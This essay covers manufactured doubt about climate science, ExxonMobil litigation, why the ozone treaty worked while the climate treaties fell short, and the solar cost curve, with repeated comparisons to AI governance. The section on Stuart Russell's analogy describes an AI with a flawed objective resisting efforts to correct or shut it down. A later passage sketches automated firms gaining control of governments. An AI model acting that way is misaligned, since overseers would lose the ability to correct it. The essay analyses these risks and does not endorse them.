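Manufactured doubt is the deliberate exaggeration of scientific uncertainty by people who know the evidence better than their audience does. It works because every science has open questions. In the 1990s climate scientists disagreed about clouds, the oceans and the timing of the warming, but hardly any of them disputed that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet. A newspaper reader can't easily tell a dispute over clouds from a dispute over whether to worry, and a reporter who quotes one scientist from each "side" makes the sides look equal in size. If a government is waiting for certainty, campaigners can delay action without winning the argument, just by keeping the question open, and oil companies can keep selling in the meantime.

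The tobacco industry had adopted the strategy of spreading doubt decades earlier. In 1969, a cigarette executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." Some of the same people were involved in both industries' efforts. The physicist Frederick Seitz advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on its research funding and later chaired a think tank that disputed global warming and received money from ExxonMobil.

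The United States never ratified the Kyoto treaty, but this does not prove that the campaign prevented ratification. In an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017), Americans who read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their own estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. People who also read about a petition on which thousands of supposed scientists denied that humans are causing warming showed no such increase. This means that spreading doubt can change what people believe, at least during an experiment.

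President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty in 2001. For a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that June, State Department officials prepared notes thanking its members and telling them that he had rejected it "in part, based on input from you". The officials may have exaggerated to flatter their guests, as is normal in diplomacy, but they did not write the notes for the public.

The best estimate of an effect on legislation is for a later bill and covers lobbying of every kind. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a national limit on emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) used share prices to work out which firms stood to gain or lose from the bill, and compared what those firms spent on lobbying. They estimated that the lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That is a substantial effect, but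 the bill might well have failed without the lobbying.

The Senate's earlier vote on Kyoto suggests a different cause, the worry that other countries would free ride. In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. Many of them accepted the science but objected that China and India would not have to cut their emissions. The industry's advertisements that autumn made the same complaint: "It's not global and it won't work." This argument would have worked just as well on a public that fully understood the science. Doubt also explains little about countries such as China, whose leaders expanded coal power for economic growth.

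Manufactured doubt therefore probably delayed regulation in the United States, though nobody can say by how many years. Even without that doubt, governments would have had strong reasons to wait for each other to act.

### ExxonMobil's reply and the lawsuits

ExxonMobil denies hiding its research. It points to more than 50 published papers, says it has discussed climate risks openly for decades, and accuses its critics of picking out damaging sentences. Supran and Oreskes largely accept this as an account of ExxonMobil's science, but they accuse the company of telling the public something different.

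Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment making two objections to Supran and Oreskes's study of the company's climate communications. He argued that they had examined less than 3 per cent of the advertorials in the *New York Times*, and that they had conflated Exxon, which did most of the research, with Mobil, which ran most of the advertisements. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answer that at most 4 per cent of the advertorials took any position on global warming. They examined 1,448 advertisements and reached the same conclusion as before.

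The second objection is stronger, since a company cannot conceal what only its competitor knows, but Mobil knew a good deal too. In a 1983 status report, its staff described estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.7 to 3.3 °C of warming. They also warned that the government might restrict fossil fuels if the greenhouse effect became an urgent national concern. After the 1999 merger, a single company published both the papers and the advertisements.

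Both sides have interests in the dispute. In Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil’s Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers*, an ExxonMobil spokesman objected that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which helps finance lawsuits against energy companies, had paid for the research. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert input to some of those lawsuits. They complain in turn that Swarup relied on a critical review without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid its author. These interests matter less than they might because the memos and advertisements are public and anyone can compare them.

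ExxonMobil won the one case that has reached a verdict. In 2018 the state of New York sued it for misleading investors, alleging that it publicly gave one estimate of the future cost of climate rules but used lower ones in its own planning. The state dropped two of its four counts during closing arguments in November 2019. ExxonMobil (2020) argued in a court filing that the state had thereby conceded it had no evidence that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on its statements. A month after the closing arguments, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for the company on the remaining counts. He noted that this was a securities case and that he was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for climate change. The verdict covered what the company told investors about its accounts, and did not decide whether its advertisements misled the public.

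The lawsuits about public deception are mostly at an early stage. According to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*, none of the local and state governments' claims for climate damages had reached trial by August 2026. On 5 October the US Supreme Court heard an attempt by the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor to end a suit by the city and county of Boulder. According to Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, the questions before the justices are whether federal law rules out state claims over emissions that cross borders and whether the court has jurisdiction to hear the case yet.

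Kusnetz (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. The Trump administration urged the justices to end the suit, Thakore and Kim (2026) report in *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome still looked open after the argument. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so the court could split four to four, which would let the Boulder suit continue without settling the others. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to shield the companies from such claims.

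Lower courts have let several cases proceed. Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death* reports that a Washington state judge ruled that oil companies must answer a suit over the death of Juliana Leon in the 2021 heatwave. In Oregon, Multnomah County (2026) announced that a judge had denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss its suit, which seeks over $51 billion for harms including those from the same heatwave. In Massachusetts, the attorney general accuses ExxonMobil of deceiving consumers and investors, and the company calls the case baseless and politically motivated. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that her office's latest filings contain previously undisclosed papers about the company's internal deliberations.

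These suits have made documents public, but they have been slow to restrain the industry. Most of the disputed conduct took place more than twenty years ago, and no oil company has yet lost a trial over it.

### An industry compared to an AI that "has won"

Stuart Russell explains his fears about AI by comparing the fossil fuel industry to an AI system that "has won" against humanity. He likens a corporation to a machine with human parts and a badly chosen goal, earning profits without counting the damage. When people noticed the damage and tried to correct the goal, the industry influenced public opinion and politicians until the attempt failed. AI safety researchers worry that software could follow the same sequence, because a capable system with a flawed objective would have a reason to stop anyone from changing that objective. Critch and Russell call the industry "very difficult to shut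 down or even regulate", even though it consists of human institutions.

Much of the oil industry's strength came from selling something people needed every day, so it would have been hard to close even if it had been honest. The word "won" is misleading because it suggests that the industry survived mainly by outwitting people.

Competition did not force Exxon to mislead the public. In 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, publicly acknowledged that the danger was serious enough to act on, and BP left the Global Climate Coalition. BP continued to sell oil profitably. Competition pushed both companies to keep drilling, but each chose what to tell the public. The Exxon case is therefore weak evidence for a disaster that nobody intends, because some people did intend the deception. It is better evidence for a later stage of Critch's story, in which people understand the danger but an industry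 they depend on resists them.

### What AI companies admit and what they lobby for

The leaders of the main AI companies have been far more open about the worst case than oil executives were. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No oil company ever signed a comparable statement about its own product. Sceptics suspect that such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, but the companies have not hidden the general danger.

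Their openness has not made them stop. The usual defence, which Anthropic has given since its early days, is that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better for cautious developers to lead than careless ones. The same reasoning makes a single oil producer's withdrawal look pointless. It may be correct for each company and still leave all of them moving faster than they would like.

The details are harder for outsiders to see. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.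 A separate METR review that month concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to keep the material private. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could conveniently give the same reason, and readers of the redacted version cannot tell which applies. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

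METR saw the evidence within months and was free to publish its criticism, whereas journalists obtained Exxon's memos more than thirty years after Black's briefing. But Anthropic decided what the public could read and whether METR had access.

AI companies' lobbying is closer to the oil precedent. In 2022, while its leaders publicly called for regulation, OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, and after the bill was amended, it said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

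In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation. By comparison, ExxonMobil gave about $16 million to groups that disputed global warming between 1998 and 2004. Brockman says his donations are personal, and the fund says it wants one set of national rules instead of different laws in each state. Meta also set up political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The AI industry is therefore more divided than the oil industry was in the 1990s.

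This lobbying most often argues that strict rules would slow useful inventions and let China take the lead, and most of it does not rely on doubt about the danger. The argument about China is a new version of the complaint about Kyoto, and lobbyists can win with it without deceiving anyone. Some of the people funding the lobbying do reject the danger outright. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "category error". But researchers disagree about extinction from AI far more than climate scientists did about warming in 1997. No memo has come to light showing that Andreessen privately believes the opposite, so critics who think he is mistaken lack the evidence to accuse him of faking his view.

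Historians could make the case against Exxon because its staff wrote their forecasts in plain language and kept the papers. Lawyers can demand such documents, former employees can explain them, and a judge can order a company to pay for any wrongdoing they reveal. In an AI-run economy, the equivalent knowledge might exist only in a model's unreadable parameters, as it does in Critch's story. It would then be very hard to prove in court that a firm knew its actions were harmful.

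## Why the ozone treaty worked and the climate treaties fell short

Gases released in one country spread around the world, but courts in other countries cannot order that country to stop releasing them. Governments that want to control a global pollutant therefore have to negotiate a treaty, and no higher authority can make them join it or comply with it. They have negotiated treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals and on greenhouse gases, with very different results.

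Ozone in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks CFCs apart and frees their chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

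### What the three treaties required and achieved

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Halve CFC use by 1998; later, end the use of nearly 100 chemicals | Rich countries cut emissions to 5% below 1990 on average in 2008–12 | Each country sets its own target and reports on it, but need not meet it |
| Participation | Every country | No US ratification, no targets for developing countries | Nearly every country, but the US has left twice |
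| Enforcement | Members ban trade in the chemicals with outsiders | A country that misses its target owes the shortfall plus 30% in the next period | A committee that cannot punish anyone |
| Result | Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances | Members complied, but world fossil CO2 rose by about half from 1990 to 2012 | Emissions still grow, at about half the earlier rate |

The first version of the Montreal Protocol was modest, but within five years governments had tightened it to require a full phase-out of CFCs by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The voting rules helped. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds members who voted against it.

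The 99.5 per cent figure comes from the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Ozone recovers slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). It will also cover how ozone would be affected by cooling the planet with reflective particles, an activity that no treaty was written to govern.

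The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, and a NASA scientist estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger at 2000 chlorine levels. A more lasting problem is gas leaking from factories, which are still allowed to use some ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products. These leaks, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

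Countries have also cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and within about two years emissions had fallen back.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, but nine of them did so by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe before anyone signed the treaty. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew before it had to make up the shortfall. The penalty for missing a target was a tougher one in the next period, and a country could avoid it by not accepting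 a target for that period. The amendment setting the second round of targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the day that round ended.

The negotiators in Paris gave up on binding targets. This let nearly every country join, including China and India, and it let President Barack Obama join without the approval of the Senate, which had been hostile to Kyoto. But it also let a later president leave just as easily.

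### Ten countries and a shared cost

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, explained much of the difference between Montreal and Kyoto in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argued that an environmental treaty has to be self-enforcing because nobody can force a country to join or comply. Each country must do better by joining and complying than by staying out, given what the others do.

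Suppose ten identical countries can each pay 5 to cut their emissions, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 5 = 5, and if none do, each gets 0. But a country that cuts pays 5 and gets back only 1 from its own cut, so it loses 4 whatever the others do. For example, if the other nine cut, it gets 5 by joining them and 9 by free riding. All ten countries face the same incentive, so if each acts in its own interest, none cut and each gets 0.

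Some cooperation can survive without a penalty. Suppose six countries sign a treaty and keep cutting only while doing so benefits them as a group. Each member gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the remaining five would get 5 − 5 = 0 from continuing, so they stop. The country that left then gets 0 too, so it does better by staying. But if there are seven members, one can leave and the other six will still benefit from cutting, so the country that left gets 6 instead of 2. Membership therefore stops at six, with each member getting 1 and each of the four outsiders getting 6.

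If each cut brought every country a benefit of 2, full cooperation would be worth 15 to each country instead of 5. Yet the treaty would have only three members, because three countries would gain from cutting together even if no one else did, and the rest could rely on them to do it. In Barrett's models, voluntary treaties often achieve least when cooperation would be worth most.

The last two columns of the table add a trade penalty, in which treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders. These columns include the value of the trade that a country keeps, assuming trade with each partner is worth 1.

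| Others that have joined | Cuts, no penalty | Free rides, no penalty | Joins, with trade ban | Stays out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 9 |

With a trade ban, a country is better off staying out until seven others have joined, and better off joining after that. Once everyone is in, nobody wants to leave, and the members never have to use the ban. Getting to seven is difficult because early joiners risk being among only a few members. A treaty can remove that risk by taking effect only once enough countries have signed. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals.

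A cheaper substitute can make a treaty unnecessary. If it lowers the cost of cutting from 5 to 0.8, a country gains 0.2 by cutting even if nobody else does. A fall to 3 would not be enough by itself, but the treaty would then need only six members, instead of seven, to tip the others.

Payments can bring in a country that would otherwise refuse. The country loses 4 on balance by cutting emissions, while the other nine gain 9 in total. If each of the nine pays it 0.5, it receives 4.5 and all ten countries come out ahead. But each of the nine would rather the other eight paid, so raising the money is a smaller version of the same problem.

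### How the ozone treaty met these conditions

The United States, the largest CFC user, hardly faced this problem. Barrett cites US government estimates that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and, even if it acted alone, bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly from avoided skin cancer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares these figures with an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Economists now put climate damage much higher, but American politicians at the time saw numbers like these.

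CFCs also had few producers. The American chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, which brought in only a few per cent of its revenue. DuPont spent years disputing the science, much as Exxon later did, but in 1986 it came to support international limits. It could expect to sell the replacements, probably at higher prices. Oil companies had no comparable product to switch to.

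Substitutes for CFCs were only partly ready in 1987. Spray cans could already use other propellants, but replacing the CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont had shelved its search for alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it as they became likely again. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped create the substitutes that made it cheap to comply.

The trade rules banned members from trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later from importing products from those countries that contained them, such as refrigerators. Barrett thinks other countries believed members would enforce the bans because doing so would benefit the members. Without the bans, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported from there.

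China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty at first, because they wanted cheap refrigerators and had not caused the problem. In 1990 rich countries agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to substitute chemicals, and both joined soon afterwards. In November 2026 members set the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, almost half of it unspent money from earlier rounds.

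It is hard to say how much each condition contributed, since they all arrived together and there is only one ozone treaty. But the same treaty has since had some success with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that many manufacturers used to replace CFCs. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well, again with payments to poorer countries and a ban on trade with countries that don't join, which starts in 2033. The US Senate approved this agreement by 69 votes to 27. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the world's production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. The agreement should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

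Most of these conditions do not hold for carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, their producers are numerous and often state-owned, and until recently clean substitutes cost more. Neither Kyoto nor Paris has a trade penalty. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" of countries that would put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. The European Union has begun a narrower scheme, which charges for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement. Many developing countries regard it as protectionist.

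### The position in late 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports every year on the gap between countries' plans and the Paris goals of keeping warming well below 2 °C and aiming for 1.5 °C. According to the October report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before. UNEP now considers warming past 1.5 °C unavoidable. On its most hopeful path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and then falls. Staying on that path would require a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2035, but current pledges add up to 11 to 15 per cent.

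The shortfall against UNEP's 1.5 °C path in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes a year. It would have been 25 billion under last year's path, which assumed that deep cuts began in 2020. The new path assumes that they began in 2025, according to UNEP's summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). So the smaller gap reflects a less ambitious target more than any progress on emissions.

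Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that UNEP expects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges. Every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

The 2026 UN climate summit, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November, two days late. Delegates settled 36 agenda items, including some on finance and adaptation, but disputes over fossil fuels kept them from agreeing on the main political declaration (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned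 moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Europeans could reply that a climate agreement is worth little if it doesn't mention the main cause of climate change.

Deadlock was likely because countries have never agreed on how to vote at climate summits, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined states can block the rest. Delegates in Antalya also failed to agree on changes to decision-making and postponed the subject until next year.

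The United States was by then outside the Paris Agreement. President Donald Trump took it out in 2020, President Joe Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered US withdrawal from the IPCC and the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice.

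In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its "endangerment finding", a 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars, and the agency also relied on it to regulate other sources. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) dates the first lawsuit against the repeal to 18 February. Francis Menton strongly supports the repeal, but readers can check the date in the court's public docket. At the end of July about 20 states asked for a 30-day pause so that the agency would redo part of its analysis. By mid-August the judges had set no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science. The EPA has meanwhile moved to repeal further rules, which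 Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes as groundwork for leaving climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it.

One of the EPA's reasons for the repeal is the free rider's argument. According to the states' motion, quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), the agency considers it "futile" to regulate vehicle emissions. American road vehicles emit roughly 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Fifty years at that rate would warm the planet by about 0.03 °C, which is small, but more than ExxonMobil's products have caused in the company's entire history. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the case that led to the endangerment finding.

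### Did climate diplomacy fail?

Projected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement, but the size of the drop depends on the starting point. Defenders of the agreement often say that the world was heading for 4 °C before it and is now heading for less than 3. In 2014 the IPCC gave a range of 3.7 to 4.8 °C by 2100, but that assumed no further effort to cut emissions. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, projected 3.6 °C from the policies in force in 2015 and about 2.6 °C ten years later. UNEP's comparison starts at 3 to 3.5 °C, so on its figures the outlook has improved by between 0.2 and 0.7 °C. UNEP now expects more warming than it did in 2025, when it expected 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries kept their pledges.

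Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. Without that slowdown, the world would now emit about 5 billion more tonnes a year. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Solar power became cheap largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. China's economy, which had driven much of the earlier growth in emissions, also slowed.

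Kyoto's direct effect was tiny. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that it lowered emissions within the committed countries by about 7 per cent. That is less than a billion tonnes a year, which over the five years of the first period would have avoided roughly 0.002 °C of warming. They also found that these countries imported more goods made with fossil fuels, so the emissions caused by their consumption did not fall.

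The Paris Agreement is harder to judge because any effect it has comes through national laws. Britain adopted a target of net zero emissions in 2019, after its official advisers said the Paris goals called for one. China promised carbon neutrality the following year. Governments might have done some of this without the treaty, and we can't know how much. Climate treaties have probably lowered projected warming by a few tenths of a degree at most, with cheaper technology and slower growth accounting for much of the rest of the drop. That would still be a large benefit for a treaty with no penalties. But climate diplomacy has failed to make unwilling governments cut emissions.

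The ozone treaty may have done more for the climate than Kyoto, because CFCs also trap heat. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the ozone treaty would be preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five or six times the reduction Kyoto aimed for.

### Which conditions would hold for AI-run industry

If automated factories began to release a gas that made the air dangerous to breathe, governments could detect it, because instruments measure a gas the same way whoever emits it. The CFC-11 case shows that outsiders can also trace a gas to a region, but finding the factory is harder. Observed levels of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, do not match what countries report. In November 2026, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed only to study the discrepancy further and encourage voluntary data sharing. They could not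 agree on new measures against illegal trade.

Whether substitutes could be found would depend on the kind of damage. If the harm came from one chemical, engineers could look for another, and capable AI systems would probably speed up the search. But the companies in Critch's production web also use up farmland and fresh water because they produce so much. That problem resembles fossil energy more than CFCs, since the only remedy may be to produce less.

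A trade ban would work early on but become less effective later. Today an AI company depends on foreign chips, customers and electricity equipment, so a coalition could make staying out very expensive. But firms in the production web trade mostly with each other. Suppose a country that hosts such firms gains only 0.2 from trade with each treaty member. If it refuses to join the other nine countries, it loses 1.8 in trade but saves 4 by not cutting, so it stays out.

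The treaty also works only if its signatories value the result. In Barrett's example, each country gets a benefit of 1 from cleaner air because the people who govern it breathe that air. If automated firms that did not need the air gained control over a government's decisions, that government's benefit would fall to 0, and it would gain nothing even from a perfectly enforced agreement.

Writers on AI governance have mostly used the two treaties to think about limits on AI development, not about pollution. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list coordination failures among the things that make every AI risk worse. They point out that these failures can stop people from acting even when they all agree on the problem, and Barrett's ten countries are in that position.

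Some advocates of AI regulation want any agreement to make leaving costly, as Montreal does and Paris does not. A country can leave either treaty with a year's notice, but countries stay in the ozone treaty because they would lose trade by leaving. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something close to this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries that regulate AI properly, and members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or buy goods made with their AI. The plan has the same problem as the trade ban in the example, because it needs enough large economies to join at the start. For AI, that almost certainly means both the United States and China.

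Another proposal is to ban the sale of models that exceed legal thresholds for certain dangerous abilities. Its supporters cite the measurable limits in the Montreal Protocol. The comparison is weaker here because a model's measured ability depends on who tests it and how hard they try, while a kilogram of CFC-11 is the same everywhere.

Existing international commitments on AI look more like Paris. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Each company sets its own limits, and nobody can penalise a company that exceeds them. AI also lacks the features that made CFCs easy to give up. The companies' whole business depends on it, governments expect military and economic advantages from it, and no safe substitute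 offers the same power at a lower price.

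## Cheap solar power and falling emissions in rich countries

In Barrett's example of ten countries, a cheap enough substitute makes a treaty unnecessary. Solar power is the nearest real case. In 2010, electricity from a new large solar farm cost about $400 per megawatt-hour (a British household uses roughly one megawatt-hour in four months). By 2025 the cost had fallen by 89 per cent to $44, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). These levelised costs are everything the owner spends over the plant's life, including interest, divided by the electricity it produces. More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant in the same market.

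Companies with no interest in the climate now buy solar panels to save money, and emissions have fallen in many rich countries while their economies grew. This is the best evidence that market economies can correct environmental harm. But for most of its history solar power was far too expensive to compete, and governments had to pay for it first.

### From German roofs to Chinese factories

Bell Laboratories in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. For two decades almost the only customers were satellite builders. In the 1970s a company financed by Exxon cut the price to about $20 a watt and sold panels to power warning lights on offshore oil platforms.

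Japan began to subsidise household rooftop solar panels in 1994. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, praises the scheme's design because the subsidy shrank on a known timetable, reaching zero after ten years, which let manufacturers plan. Germany copied much of it in its Renewable Energy Law of 2000. Grid companies had to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years, initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for power. Customers covered the extra cost through their bills. Italy, Spain and other countries offered similar tariffs. World solar capacity grew from 1.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2000 to over 67 GW in 2011, and the UK Energy Research Centre (2013) attributes that growth to policy.

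Germany's solar tariff was set by law and did not keep up when panel prices dropped unexpectedly fast in 2009. Solar projects became very profitable, investors built far more than the government had planned, and the cost of the programme became a political problem, as Climate Policy Initiative's *Survey of Photovoltaic* (2011) describes. Germany cut the tariff sharply in the following years.

By then Chinese entrepreneurs had built large factories to supply the German market, often with cheap land and loans from local governments. As European demand weakened, China introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011. Gregory Nemet, who has written a history of cheap solar power, says that German demand "catalyzed the learning curve" and that Chinese manufacturers then refined production until solar could compete with coal (University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Plunging solar energy prices spell bright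 future for clean electricity*). China now has more than 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make solar panels.

### The learning curve

A learning curve describes how the price of a product falls as people make more of it. For solar panels, each doubling of the total capacity ever installed has lowered the price by a roughly similar percentage:

price = starting price × (capacity ÷ starting capacity)^−b

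If b is 0.322, each doubling of capacity multiplies the price by 2^−0.322, or 0.8, a fall of 20 per cent. Panel prices fell at about that rate between 1968 and 1998, while capacity doubled more than thirteen times. At a 20 per cent fall per doubling, a panel that starts at $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $33 after five and $11 after ten, when capacity is 1,024 times its starting level.

Since 2010 the cost of solar electricity has fallen by 89 per cent as capacity has grown from about 40 GW to about 2,400 GW. That is about six doublings, so the cost fell by an average of 31 per cent with each one. Dardour and colleagues estimate that the cost of building a solar farm falls by 34 per cent per doubling, with regional figures from 15 per cent in Brazil to 49 per cent in Europe.

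Early doublings of the world's solar capacity cost much less than later ones. In 2000, a doubling took only 1.4 GW of new panels, so one medium-sized country could push the price down for everyone. Doubling today's capacity would take nearly five years, even at 2025's record pace of more than 500 GW a year. German customers who paid extra in 2004 helped make panels cheap for Indians in 2024. This was a positive externality, because most of the benefit went to people who had not paid for it. No private company had a good reason to spend that money, since its competitors would have benefited from the lower prices too.

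The curve describes past prices and doesn't prove that building more panels makes them cheaper, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. Between about 2004 and 2008, capacity kept doubling but prices barely fell because refined silicon was scarce. Panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built too many factories and were selling at close to cost. Investment in clean-technology factories has since roughly halved, and Dardour and colleagues expect costs to fall more slowly from here.

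Solar panels also produce nothing at night, and the $44 figure doesn't account for this. Batteries increasingly fill this gap. In 2025 they cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, 95 per cent less than in 2010. In sunny regions, solar farms with enough batteries to run almost around the clock now deliver power for $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China and more than $100 for new gas plants, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). But in the United States, where gas is cheap and permits are slow, solar power averages $62 per megawatt-hour even without batteries, while power from a new gas plant costs about $53.

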